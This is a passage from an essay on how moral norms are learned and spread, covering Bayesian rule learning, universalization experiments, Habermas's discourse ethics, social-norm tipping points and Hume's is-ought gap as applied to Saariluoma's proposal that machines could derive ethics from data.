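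Other tests of moral judgment also show only small differences linked to psychopathy. *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy had a correlation of 0.16 with unusual answers to dilemmas such as the footbridge case, and 0.10 with less advanced reasoning on tests derived from Kohlberg's work. Even the larger correlation means psychopathy accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers. The pooled studies didn't include the moral-conventional task, so they can't settle the dispute about Blair's result, but they make a general failure to understand morality less likely. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) found a more specific difference, with psychopathic offenders judging accidental harm more leniently than other offenders did.

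Maaike Cima and colleagues found that psychopathic offenders judged moral dilemmas much as other people do, and concluded that these offenders know right from wrong but don't care. This is plausible, since someone can learn from others that hitting is worse than talking in class, and give the right answers in an interview, without minding either. So an adult's normal answers don't show how he learned them, or whether he could have worked them out if nobody around him had minded hitting.

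### A rule with a feeling behind it

Blair derives the rule against harm from feeling alone. In his account, healthy people find the distress of others unpleasant from the start. When a child hits her brother, she sees him cry, and her brain links hitting to that unpleasant sight. In the formula for prediction errors, the brother's tears are the −1. The link survives even if a teacher allows hitting, because her brother still cries. Talking in class doesn't make anyone cry, so the child objects to it only while a rule forbids it.

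This explains why a three-year-old could make the distinction without abstract reasoning. Blair adds that children with autism make it too, despite marked difficulties with planning and controlling their thoughts. But Ayars's point that an aversion doesn't amount to a moral objection also applies to an aversion to other people's distress. People may hate to see a toddler scream during a vaccination, but they don't blame the nurse.

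In *Norms with feeling* (2002), the philosopher Shaun Nichols proposed that people need both a learned body of information about which acts are prohibited, which he calls a normative theory, and an emotional response to an act to treat it as a moral wrong. People who have only the rule treat it as a convention, like the ban on talking in class, while those who have only the feeling can be upset without judging the act wrong, like the people watching the vaccination. A betrayed confidence involves both, because the friend's distress is upsetting and people know a rule against betraying confidences.

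The two accounts differ about acts that arouse strong feelings but have no distressed victim. Nichols predicted that people would treat a rule against such an act as more than a convention, and tested this with disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as spitting at the table. His participants distinguished these from ordinary breaches of convention in the same ways that people distinguish moral offences. Blair could reply that disgust supports a separate kind of morality, which he thinks people may learn from the disgusted faces of others. Later research found that people judge a spitting dinner guest mainly by whether he affects anyone badly, which suggests that Nichols's participants may have been thinking of the other diners.

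Nichols's account seems to fit the case of the man with the secrets better. It explains why his bad feeling isn't enough by itself, and what the feeling does once he has a rule. But it doesn't explain where the rule comes from, so it needs a further theory of how people learn which acts are prohibited.

### Three rebukes and the size principle

Children never receive a complete list of prohibitions. They hear adults object to particular acts and have to work out what those acts have in common. Bayesian learning is a method for doing this. The learner starts with several possible rules, gives each an initial probability, and raises the probability of the rules that make the observed cases more likely.

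Suppose a girl is deciding between two rules about secrets. The narrow rule is "don't reveal a secret", which she can break by telling it or by writing it down for someone. The broad rule is "don't let a secret get out", which she can break in the same two ways, but also by failing to hide a letter her friend left lying about or failing to stop someone else from talking. She hears adults rebuke people three times, twice for telling a secret and once for writing one down.

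Both rules fit all three rebukes. But if the narrow rule is correct and each kind of violation is equally common, each rebuke had a probability of 1/2. Under the broad rule, the probability was only 1/4. For all three together, the probabilities are:

Narrow rule: (1/2)³ = 1/8

Broad rule: (1/4)³ = 1/64

The evidence favours the narrow rule by 8 to 1. According to the size principle, when several rules fit the examples, the examples favour the narrowest one, and more strongly with each new example. If the broad rule were correct, it would be a strange coincidence that nobody ever got into trouble for ignoring a letter. The girl's initial opinion also matters, so if she first thought the broad rule twice as likely, she would end up favouring the narrow one by only 4 to 1. A single rebuke for leaving the letter out would eliminate the narrow rule.

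The 8 to 1 ratio depends on where the examples come from. Adults can easily notice someone telling a secret, but they rarely know who walked past a letter. If nine out of ten rebukes would be for telling or writing even under the broad rule, three such rebukes favour the narrow rule by only about 1.4 to 1, and the girl would be wrong to feel confident.

A learner can also make the rule too narrow. If all three secrets happened to be about money, the size principle favours "don't reveal secrets about money" over a rule about secrets in general. A sensible learner avoids this by giving such rules a low probability in advance, but to do so she must already have some idea of which differences matter.

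### Rules about acts and rules about outcomes

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues use the size principle to explain why so many moral rules concern what people do and not simply what happens. An act-based rule prohibits intentionally producing an outcome but not merely allowing it, while a rule about outcomes covers both. The act-based rule is narrower, so a child who hears only about people who intentionally produced the outcome should infer that rule.

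This offers a different explanation of why people refuse to push the man off the footbridge. Greene attributed the refusal to a strong emotional reaction, while other researchers, inspired by Noam Chomsky's theory of language, proposed that humans are born with a moral grammar. Both explanations may be unnecessary if children infer "don't kill people" from the examples available to them, and not "keep the number of deaths as low as possible". They would then have learned that the rule still applies when killing one person would save five.

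In experiments on learning unfamiliar rules, Nichols and colleagues found that participants inferred that a rule was about acts after learning of just one violation, in which somebody intentionally caused the forbidden outcome. This is faster than the size principle alone would suggest, since one rebuke in the secrets example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1. The participants seem to have expected an act-based rule before they saw any evidence.

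The expectation that a new rule will be about acts could be innate, but Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, argue that people could have learned it. They use the philosopher Nelson Goodman's idea of an overhypothesis, a generalisation about generalisations. If every bag of marbles you have opened contained marbles of one colour, you can infer from a single red marble that the rest of a new bag is probably red. Similarly, if most of the rules you know are about acts, you will expect the next one to be about acts too. If the expectation is learned, someone who grew up with rules about outcomes should expect new rules to be about outcomes, whereas an innate bias should be harder to change.

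Children also have to learn whose interests count. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2017) represent this as a set of weights that people attach to the welfare of others, such as relatives, friends and strangers. If a girl's aunt keeps a friend's secret even though telling it would have got the aunt's son a job, the girl can infer that her aunt gives friends a lot of weight. By watching several adults, she can estimate what people around her generally value, and use that estimate to interpret someone she barely knows. This partly fills a gap in Saariluoma's model, which has no rule for weighing one person's feelings against another's. But the girl learns the weights that adults already use, so if they ignore residents with dementia, she will probably learn to do the same.

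Bayesian rule learning has a similar limitation. It describes how a rule passes from one person to the next, so the girl needs adults who already disapprove of something. The man could apply the same calculation to his own three bad experiences, but he would learn only what upsets his friends, not what is forbidden.

### "What if everyone did that?"

People can also work out a rule that nobody has taught them, about a harm that nobody has suffered. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) studied how people do this through universalization, which means judging an act by imagining what would happen if everybody felt free to do it. Society would collapse if everybody became a dentist, but everybody is already free to become one, and this does no harm because few people want to.

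To separate this from other ways of judging, Levine and colleagues wrote a story about 20 holidaymakers who fish in a lake. A new hook lets people catch far more fish. If fewer than three people use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish die out by the end of the summer. One of the holidaymakers, John, wants to use it. In one version of the story, nobody else is interested, while in the other, the other 19 would like to use the hook but have decided against it because they worry about the fish. In both versions, John knows that there is no rule against the hook and that he will be the only one using it, so he will do no harm.

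Seventy-six per cent of participants thought John could use the hook when nobody else was interested in using it, but only 44 per cent did when everyone was. Someone who looked only at the actual results, or only at existing rules, would have no reason to answer differently in the two cases. But participants might have taken 19 people's refusal to use the hook as a norm against it. In a second experiment, the other fishermen avoided the hook because they were attached to traditional fishing, and they didn't know of any danger to the fish. John's use of it was acceptable to 93 per cent of participants if the lake could support any number of hooks, and to 51 per cent if it couldn't. The other fishermen avoided the hook in both cases, so a norm against it can't explain the difference.

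Levine and colleagues express the idea as a formula for the probability that someone finds the act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

*n* is the number of people who would do it if they felt free to, U(*n*) is how well things would go for everyone if they all did, and U(0) is how well things go if nobody does. τ sets how strongly the difference between U(*n*) and U(0) affects the judgment, and β allows for a general tendency to be strict or lenient. Suppose β is 0, τ is 2 and U(0) is 0. If only John is interested and his extra fish are worth 0.1, the probability is about 0.55. If all 20 are interested and a dead lake counts as −1, it falls to about 0.12.

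The formula counts everyone's welfare, and another experiment supported this choice. This time John ran a tour boat and wanted to use a motor oil that would kill the fish if many people used it. He didn't need the fish himself, yet acceptance still fell from 71 to 42 per cent when all the fishermen wanted the oil too, so participants were considering more than whether the plan would backfire on John.

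Not everyone thinks like this. When Levine and colleagues asked the same people about several numbers of interested fishermen, 55 per cent always accepted the use of the hook and 18 per cent always rejected it. Only the remaining 27 per cent changed their answers, mostly around the point where the fish would start to die. The researchers also excluded many participants for failing questions about the story, including 394 of the 1,000 in the first fishing experiment. The exclusions make sense, because someone who thinks others will copy John has a different reason to object, but they leave a rather select group.

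Kohlberg had thought that people reason this way only after training in philosophy. Levine and colleagues tested 191 children aged 4 to 11 with similar stories, including one about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. The children were more likely to object if all the others wanted a stone too, but the tendency was weak. Of the 180 children who judged two stories, 143 gave the same answer to both, 26 changed their answer in the expected direction and 11 changed it in the opposite direction.

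Levine and colleagues don't claim that universalization explains every rule. They mention that betraying a friend is wrong for other reasons, since a single betrayal is harmful enough. But universalization might explain an objection to leaks that nobody discovers. If the man tells the secret to a stranger on a train, his friend will almost certainly never find out. If everybody felt free to do this, people would have good reason to stop confiding in one another. A separate experiment would need to test whether people actually object to harmless leaks on these grounds.

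### Generalising before the evidence is in

The philosopher Peter Railton (2016), in *Moral Learning*, offers a way to connect learning from feelings, inferring rules and imagining what others would do. He thinks people learn about morality with the same general abilities they use to learn about the physical world, and don't need a special moral faculty. He starts from Hume, who noticed that people's experiences are particular and brief, while the beliefs they form are general and lasting. Logic alone can't get people from those experiences to those beliefs. Hume's answer was that the mind extends a pattern to new cases by default and corrects it when its expectations fail.

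After the first betrayal, the man therefore already expects that telling other friends' secrets will hurt them, and he doesn't need more cases to form a rule. Later he hesitates to repeat the story his friend told everyone at the party, then sees that nobody minds. He learns that his expectation was too broad, because public news is no longer a secret.

Railton supports the general idea with research on rats. As a rat learns a maze, its brain forms a map of the maze that doesn't depend on where the rat is. While the rat rests, activity in this map runs through routes it has taken and begins to put together short cuts it has never tried. He argues that infants form evaluations of people and actions that are similarly independent of their own point of view. Judging a betrayal is very different from learning a maze, but a norm has to be similarly independent of the man's point of view. The value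 Q records only how telling secrets has turned out for him, while a norm has to represent a betrayal as bad for whoever confided the secret, whether or not that person is his friend.

According to Hume, sympathy helps build this broader view because it lets people imagine being in somebody else's position. Railton lists several features that would make the result recognisably moral, including impartiality, generality, independence from any special authority, and concern with harm and benefit. The ban on chewing gum is general but depends on the school's authority. The man's reluctance doesn't depend on any authority, but it isn't impartial. The judgment about John's hook fits better because it treats John like everyone else and doesn't depend on any authority.

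Saariluoma doesn't explain how people apply a primary ethical schema from one episode to other cases. This research suggests that a schema is a piece of evidence from which people construct rules, rather than a small rule itself. People can use several schemas to decide between a narrow rule and a broad one. They can also combine familiar elements in imagination to judge something nobody has done yet, such as emptying a lake of fish with a new hook. This requires an addition to Saariluoma's order of events, because people imagine the bad situation rather than experience it.

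Schemas remain useful after a person has formed a rule. Railton points out that people still have to work out how to apply an abstract rule, and that a further rule for applying it would itself need another. Even if the man sincerely accepts "don't reveal secrets", he still has to recognise that raising an eyebrow at the right moment can reveal one. Remembering how a friend reacted to a similar hint would probably help him more than a longer definition.

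The hardest part is choosing which features of a case to generalise from. Levine and colleagues ask why people who judge John on 17 July consider the rule "everybody may use the hook" and not "everybody named John may use the hook" or "everybody may use the hook on 17 July". This is Saariluoma's problem of relevance again, and the size principle makes it worse by favouring the most specific rule that fits. Experience with other rules presumably teaches people to ignore names and dates. That experience helps less in deciding whether the man did wrong because he broke a promise, because the news was about a job, or because he told a colleague. His friend could tell him which of these hurt her.

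## How discussion and social pressure turn private rules into shared norms

Once the man's friend has told him what hurt her, their other friends can join the argument. Saariluoma calls this stage social discourse. He follows Habermas here but uses the word "discourse" more broadly, to include casual conversation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, people engage in discourse in Habermas's sense only when they give reasons for a disputed claim in order to convince everyone taking part.

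His wider sense conflates two processes. A group can test a rule by argument, and its members can accept it because they find the reasons convincing. A rule can also spread because people copy one another, want approval or fear blame. The man might stop passing on secrets because his friends have persuaded him, or because they have stopped inviting him to dinner. He keeps the secrets in both cases, but losing the invitations gives him no reason to think the rule is a good one.

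### Habermas's test for a norm

In *Communicative Ethics*, Habermas (1998) considers societies whose members no longer share a religion or a way of life, but still argue about right and wrong and expect reasons from each other. They have no common authority to appeal to, only the practice of arguing, so Habermas bases two principles on that practice. Under the discourse principle, people can claim a norm is valid only if everyone concerned could accept it in a practical discussion. Under the universalization principle, they test a moral norm by considering what would happen to each person's interests and values if people generally followed it, including side effects, and asking whether everyone concerned could jointly accept those results without coercion.

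They also have to accept the norm for the right kind of reason. If the man and his colleague keep each other's secrets only because each could embarrass the other, they have made a bargain, which Habermas doesn't count as agreement.

Habermas's test resembles the reasoning Levine and colleagues found in the fishing hook story, but it is stricter. Their formula adds up everyone's welfare, so a large gain for most people could outweigh a heavy loss for one. Habermas in effect lets anyone with good reasons veto a rule. He also wants people to carry out the test together, because someone who imagines alone what others could accept may just assume they share his interests.

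Habermas names four conditions that people must presuppose when they argue seriously. A group of friends could easily break all of them.

| Condition | How the friends might break it |
|---|---|
| Nobody who could make a relevant contribution is left out | They settle the matter on an evening when the woman who lost her job is away |
| Everyone has an equal chance to contribute | The most talkative friend never lets the quietest finish |
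| People mean what they say | The man praises discretion while planning to go on gossiping |
| Only the better reasons move people to say yes or no | Someone agrees because she rents her flat from the man |

### A secret that hides a danger

After their quarrel, the friends agreed that nobody should pass on what someone says in confidence unless that person is in danger and needs help. Suppose a woman in the group then tells the man, in confidence, that she drinks while looking after a neighbour's baby. She is in no particular danger herself, so the exception doesn't apply, and under the group's rule he has to keep quiet.

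The rule looked fine while only the friends discussed it, but it fails the universalization test once the baby's parents have a say. If everyone followed it, parents would leave their children with carers who other people knew were drunk, and no parent has a good reason to accept that.

Adding an exception for danger to others helps, but the woman could fairly say that she might never have told the man if she had expected him to repeat it, and then nobody would know about the drinking. The parents could answer that a secret nobody acts on doesn't protect the baby either. Perhaps they would all settle on a rule that the man should first press her to stop, and tell the parents if she doesn't. She might still object that this could cost her the job. But she would presumably want the same rule for anyone looking after a child of hers, so it is hard to see what reason she could give the others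 for rejecting it.

That last step can go wrong, because someone has to decide that her "no" rests on a bad reason. Habermas says, correctly, that participants can argue about what counts as a good argument, but a majority that has grown tired of her can also declare her unreasonable and end the discussion.

The baby can't argue, and the same problem came up with care-home residents who have severe dementia. Habermas answers that others may speak for those who cannot take part. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that this removes most of the difference between a real discussion and one person thinking carefully. If two people may stand in for everyone affected, including people not yet born, it seems one person could too. I think the critics go a little too far, since a real parent may raise something that neither friend would have thought of.

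Habermas also separates justifying a norm from applying it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, people can justify a norm only for the typical situations they foresee. In an unusual case, they need to discuss all the relevant facts and every norm that might apply. The friends would then weigh the man's promise of silence against a duty to protect children, and they may reword their rule.

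Even so, few real discussions include everyone they should. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that for many moral rules, perhaps most, people can reach only a partial justification, with arguments that don't convince everyone but that no reasonable person has conclusively defeated.

Philosophers also dispute the principles themselves. Habermas first tried to derive the universalization principle logically from the rules of argument and a minimal idea of what justifying a norm involves. Few of his readers think the derivation works, and he later defended the principle instead as the best explanation of moral practice. Some feminist critics object that a test based on what everyone could accept leaves out care for particular people. The man may owe his friend silence partly because she is his friend. Amy Allen, among others, argues that Habermas relies on a story of social progress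 with modern Europe at the top.

### Negotiating what the words mean

People who agree on "don't reveal secrets" can still disagree about what counts as revealing one. Many would say telling your wife doesn't count. The philosopher Arvan argues in *Mental Time-Travel, Semantic Flexibility, and A.I. Ethics* that people settle such questions by negotiating and renegotiating what moral terms mean. He describes this process in six steps and wants programmers to copy it.

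Suppose the man is wondering whether to tell his wife about his friend's debts. He estimates which people around him generally try to treat others fairly, and takes those people as his moral community. He then works out roughly which meanings of "revealing a secret" they tolerate, taking into account that some of them have more power than others to impose a meaning. He picks the meaning that seems best for the situation, within that range or close to its edge, and tells his wife. His friend hears about it and is annoyed, so the man has to defend his choice or change his mind. Whatever he does becomes another example for the next person who wonders about telling a spouse.

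Arvan argues that people are willing to go through the six steps because they can imagine possible futures. They have felt regret and worry about feeling it again, so they care how others will react. He cites experiments in which prompting people to think about their future made them less inclined to lie or cheat. Those experiments support the link between foresight and honesty, but they don't show that people go through the six steps.

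Arvan's account explains how a norm's meaning can shift over generations while its wording stays the same. It explains less about where norms come from, because he defines the moral community by principles of fairness that its members already hold, such as avoiding coercion and helping one another. This definition excludes racists from the negotiation, so a fair person needn't adjust his idea of harm to suit someone who thinks slavery harmless. That seems right in his example, but a group could use the same reasoning to exclude anybody who challenges it. The family that protects its violent member would probably say that the daughter who talks to the police has put herself outside the community.

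### What others do and what they expect

Habermas admits that arguments have limited power over behaviour. Someone can know what he ought to do and still do something else, because good reasons compete with his other motives. Social pressure can motivate him when the argument alone does not.

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri included this pressure in her definition of a social norm in *The Grammar of Society* (2006). In her account, a social norm exists when enough people know a rule and prefer to follow it on two conditions. They must expect most others in their group to follow it, and believe that most others think they ought to follow it and may punish them if they don't. The man meets these conditions if he keeps secrets because his friends do and because he expects them to blame him for talking. If he would keep secrets even among people who all gossiped and saw nothing wrong with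 it, he is following a personal moral conviction rather than a social norm in her sense.

Her definition doesn't require anyone to like the rule. People only have to believe that the others do.

Small differences between groups can have large effects because each person's behaviour depends on everyone else's. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed this with a simple model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Suppose ten people in an office all pass on secrets, and each would stop once a certain number of the others, called that person's threshold, had stopped. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9. The person with threshold 0 stops unprompted, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to stop. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten keep secrets.

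If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would stop, nobody else would be willing to be second, and nine people would go on gossiping. Yet the average threshold would rise only from 4.5 to 4.6. A visitor to both offices would probably conclude that one was full of decent people and the other wasn't, although the two groups' attitudes are almost identical.

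One person's change of mind can also spread the norm through the second office. If the most reluctant person, whose threshold is 9, decides to keep secrets whatever anyone else does, two people now keep them. That is enough for the two people whose threshold is 2 to join, and everybody else follows.

### When a quarter of the group holds out

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how large a determined minority must be to change a social convention. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Finds Tipping Point for Large-Scale Social Change*, they paid ten groups of 20 people to agree on a linguistic norm. Participants met online in changing pairs and had to give the same name to a picture of a face. Once a group had settled on a name, people working for the experimenters began to insist on a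 different one.

The experimenters put these confederates into groups where anyone could meet anyone else, and varied their share of the group. The new name took over once confederates made up about 25 per cent of a group, or five people out of 20. Just below that level, they had very little effect. Centola said in Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* that campaigners who have almost reached the threshold may give up because they can't tell how close they are.

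He applied the result to movements such as #MeToo, but naming a face is not a moral choice, and the participants earned money by matching their partners' answers. People who believe that a rule protects them, or who profit from breaking it, should be harder to persuade. Centola and colleagues expect the critical share to vary between social settings rather than always being 25 per cent.

But the experiment isolates the second process well, because the confederates changed what a whole group did by repeating the new name, without arguing for it.

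### Outrage and approval online

People also spread norms by showing what they feel about those who break them. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), William Brady and colleagues analysed over 560,000 Twitter messages about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. Each additional word that was both moral and emotional, such as "shame", was associated with about 20 per cent more retweets. The messages spread mostly among people with similar politics.

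Jason Burton, Nicole Cruz and Ulrike Hahn questioned this finding in *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks* (2021). They found the same pattern in some other sets of messages but not in all of them. They also showed that a deliberately meaningless measure, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appear in a message, could also seem to predict retweets. Brady and Jay Van Bavel later pooled the available data and found a smaller but still positive effect of a little over 10 per cent per word. The link is probably real, but it varies with the topic, and none of these studies can show that the words caused the sharing.

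In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), Brady, Crockett and colleagues analysed 12.7 million messages from 7,331 Twitter users to see how approval affects the person who posts. When users got more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage, they expressed more of it the next day. The effect was small, as doubled feedback was associated with a 2 to 3 per cent increase in outrage. In two experiments on a simulated platform, participants learned to choose outraged posts when these earned more likes, which is better evidence that approval caused the change.

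The Twitter user learns from prediction errors, as the man did when he came to feel bad about telling secrets, but the outcome is different. The man's −1 came from hurting a friend. For the Twitter user, r is other people's approval, which can be high whether or not anyone has suffered. Users in more politically extreme networks expressed more outrage and responded less to feedback, perhaps because they already knew what their audience expected.

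### How smoking became a moral matter

Saariluoma's doctors gave up smoking for their own good. In *The Moralization of Cigarette Smoking in the United States* (1999), Paul Rozin and Leher Singh studied how smoking later became a moral issue. They define moralization as the process by which a preference becomes a value, in one person or a whole culture. People who have moralized smoking object when others smoke, and teach their children to object.

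Rozin and Singh gave questionnaires to American students, their parents and their grandparents. People who thought smoking was immoral also tended to find it disgusting, and moral disapproval correlated more strongly with disgust than with beliefs about the health risks. This doesn't conflict with the failed experiments on bitter drinks, because here the act itself disgusted people. But a questionnaire can't show whether disgust led people to condemn smoking or the other way round.

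Evidence that smoke harms bystanders must have helped disapproval of smoking spread, because it gave non-smokers a reason that smokers could recognise. Someone could defend a ban on smoking in a hospital ward to everyone affected, including smokers, but it is much harder to defend contempt for a man who smokes alone in a field. Support for such bans and contempt for smokers spread during the same decades, and a survey of disapproval would count them together.

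### Where discussion fails

Even if nobody argues badly, the group can settle on a bad rule about secrets when the people with most to lose aren't there to give their reasons. For example, the staff who decided that care-home residents should be in bed by seven may have discussed it politely and at length without any residents present.

Power can distort how people settle on norms even when everyone is present. Habermas calls it "strategic action" when someone treats other people as means to a goal that isn't up for discussion. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, neighbours discuss how to keep their road clear of snow and agree to take turns. A rich recluse gets his part cleared by hinting to the mayor that he may withhold a campaign donation. The road is equally clear in both cases. Likewise, an employer who wants to hide unsafe working conditions can praise loyalty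 and discretion until his staff blame anyone who talks to an inspector. From outside, their silence looks just like respect for confidences.

Discussion can also push like-minded people towards extremes. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie asked small groups in two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate policy, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and members of each group differed less from one another. Most of the reasons they had exchanged supported what they already believed.

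Social pressure can go wrong by sustaining a norm that most of its followers privately reject. Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found a version of this among Princeton students in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993). Students were less comfortable with drinking on campus than they believed the average student to be, so at least some of them were wrong about their peers. Each saw the others drinking cheerfully, took it for approval, and hid their own doubts by doing the same.

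Bicchieri's definition explains why such a norm can last, since the norm depends on what people believe about each other. It also suggests a remedy, which is to correct those beliefs. *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Alessandra González and David Yanagizawa-Drott, tested this in Saudi Arabia. Most of the young married men in the study privately thought that women should be free to work outside the home, but underestimated how many others agreed. The researchers told some of them the true figure, without giving them any new argument about women and work. Of these men, 32 per cent signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of those who weren't told.

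In the family that protects its violent member, each relative may similarly want to speak up but take the others' silence as a sign that they believe in the rule. Fear is also enough to keep the rule going. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson showed mathematically in 1992 that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, however harmful, if people also punish those who fail to punish.

A follower of Habermas can accept all these cases and still keep his theory. In that theory, an actual agreement is evidence that a norm is valid only if people reached it under fair conditions. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that discovering a discussion violated one of these conditions casts doubt on its result, and that the discourse principle is mainly useful for exposing invalid norms. The staff's agreement doesn't show that the bedtime rule is right, because nobody asked the residents. The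 family's silence isn't evidence that a norm is valid either, because its members are afraid.

This reply defends the test well, but it creates two problems. No real discussion fully meets the conditions, so people can always find grounds for doubting a result they dislike. The reply also means that Habermas's account no longer describes how norms usually form, and Saariluoma needs it to. Few of the Princeton students would have defended their rule, and it survived because they never argued about it.

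## Whether the process derives values from facts

Saariluoma believes that his account of how norms arise also eliminates Hume's guillotine, the supposed gap between "is" and "ought". He calls it a pseudo-problem in both of his main papers. To judge whether he is right, we need to separate two claims that Hume made.

### What Hume claimed

One claim, about motivation, is that reason alone never moves anyone to act. Hume argues for it in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Reason compares ideas and works out what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and the sum wouldn't matter to him if he didn't care about paying. The impulse to act comes from the prospect of pain or pleasure, and reason directs it by showing what leads to them. Similarly, if the man in the example didn't care about his friend, knowing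 that his gossip would reach her wouldn't stop him.

Later in the *Treatise*, in *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, Hume applies this claim to morality. Morals influence what people do, and reason alone cannot, so people can't get their moral distinctions from reason alone. Hume says that readers who examine a wilful murder will find motives, intentions and thoughts, but no wrongness until they notice their own disapproval. He also compares someone who murders a parent with a sapling that outgrows and destroys the oak it came from. Nobody blames the sapling, even though the relation between parent and offspring is the same in both cases.

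Hume's other claim, in a single paragraph at the end of the same section, is about inference. He noticed that writers on morality argue for a while about what is the case and then suddenly switch to what ought to be. Because "ought" expresses a new relation, he thinks they should explain how they can deduce it from statements of an entirely different kind. The is-ought gap takes its name from this passage.

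Either claim could be true without the other. Suppose psychologists discovered that knowing about lung cancer makes people stop smoking, without fear or any other feeling. Hume would be wrong about motivation, but "smoking causes cancer" still wouldn't entail "people ought not to smoke". Conversely, someone might agree with Hume that only feelings motivate people, but think that facts about those feelings entail what people ought to do.

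Saariluoma doesn't separate Hume's discussion of motivation from his paragraph about "is" and "ought". The sentence that Saariluoma quoted in 2020 as Hume's statement of the is-ought problem comes from the discussion of motivation, several pages before that paragraph.

### Saariluoma's argument, premise by premise

His argument has three premises and two conclusions:

1. Hume's gap between facts and values depends on treating emotion and cognition as opposites.
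2. Psychology shows that emotion and cognition work together.
3. People do form norms from experience.
4. The gap is therefore a pseudo-problem.
5. No conceptual barrier therefore stops a machine from generating ethical norms from data.

The first premise misreads Hume, who wanted to refute the popular idea of a combat between reason and passion. According to Hume, the two cannot oppose each other, because a passion cannot be true or false. When someone learns that a fruit he longs for tastes horrible, the longing stops. Saariluoma says Hume assumed that reason cannot affect emotions, but Hume describes two ways in which it does. Reason can excite a passion by revealing that something desirable or frightening exists, and it can show people how to get or avoid that thing. In the sentence immediately after the one Saariluoma quotes, Hume writes that reason can prompt or direct a passion.

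The doctors who gave up smoking fit Hume's theory rather well. They already feared an early death, and they learned from research that cigarettes could cause one.

Saariluoma could make a better objection. Hume thought that a person's anger refers to nothing beyond itself, any more than being thirsty or tall does. If emotions include judgments, as modern appraisal theorists think, he probably drew too sharp a line between feeling and thinking. But this still doesn't show how to infer values from facts, because a friend's anger at a broken promise already presupposes that people ought to keep promises.

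The gap in inference doesn't depend on a theory of emotion. The philosopher Charles Pigden, in *Hume on Is and Ought*, traces it to a principle of logic widely accepted in Hume's time, that the conclusion of a valid argument can't contain subject matter missing from the premises. By the same principle, nobody can deduce a substantial conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that never mention them, and this doesn't reveal anything special about hedgehogs or the human mind.

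Strictly speaking, the principle has exceptions. "The friend was hurt" entails "either the friend was hurt or people ought to keep secrets", because an either-or statement is true whenever one half is. But we could replace the second half with "people ought to betray secrets" and the argument would be just as valid. Pigden has proved that any new content in the conclusion can be replaced in this way, as long as "ought" doesn't count as a logical word like "or". Gerhard Schurz has proved a similar result for systems of logic that do include "ought", provided they have no built-in principle linking it to facts. So logic alone can't take anyone from plain facts to an "ought" that favours keeping secrets over betraying them.

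The second premise is broadly right, but it doesn't help Saariluoma much. Saariluoma grants Hume's point that only emotions can settle what is valuable, then objects that there are no emotions without cognitions. If so, cognition is necessary for valuing things, but Hume denied only that it was sufficient. Hume could have accepted Saariluoma's own view that emotion and cognition have different functions and that people need both.

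### Explaining a norm and justifying it

The third premise is true as well. Saariluoma asks how people could create ethical thinking if facts had no relation to values. Hume could answer that people learn facts and respond to them with feelings they already have. He also thought the origin of those feelings needed explaining. He considered it absurd to suppose that nature had given people a separate instinct for each of their countless duties, and looked for a few general principles behind them. He saw no conflict between this search and his remark about "ought".

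An account of how emotion and cognition work together explains what causes someone to adopt a norm, but it doesn't show that the norm follows from what the person has learned. A man who feels guilty for passing on a friend's secret may conclude that nobody should pass on secrets, while someone who enjoys humiliating people may conclude that doing so is fine. Both know what gossip does to its victims, and both have combined that knowledge with a feeling and remembered the result. Their conclusions contradict each other, so they can't both follow from the facts.

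If we add their feelings to the list of facts, we can conclude that one of them dislikes hurting friends and the other enjoys it, but not which of them is right.

The smoking example seems more convincing because almost everyone shares the value involved. Written out, the inference is:

1. Smoking causes lung cancer.
2. Lung cancer ruins people's health and often kills them.
3. Therefore, people ought not to smoke.

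The conclusion follows only with the missing premise that people ought to protect their health, at least when nothing more important is at stake. A smoker who doesn't accept that premise could accept every medical finding and still prefer his cigarettes to ten more years of life. His friends might call him foolish, but he wouldn't be contradicting himself. Hume makes the same point when he writes that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer what one knows to be the lesser good.

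Someone could replace the missing premise with another fact, that a particular doctor wants to stay healthy. It would then follow that he ought to stop smoking if he wants to stay healthy, but this is only advice about how to get what he wants. It would no longer apply if he stopped caring about his health, so it isn't a norm. A norm against smoking around patients would need a different premise, such as "people ought not to endanger others".

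The pandemic laws relied on an unstated premise too, that saving lives mattered more than saving restaurants.

Saariluoma has explained how facts can influence norms, which Hume never denied, but not how a norm can follow from facts alone. Anyone defending Saariluoma's conclusion needs another argument for deriving norms from facts.

### Deriving an "ought" from a promise

Some factual words may have an "ought" built into their meaning. Pigden illustrates how meaning can support an inference that logic alone does not. "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" works because a bachelor, by definition, has no wife. Its form alone doesn't make it valid, since "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form and doesn't follow. If a definition connected some fact to an "ought" in this way, people could infer the "ought" from the fact without breaking any rule of logic.

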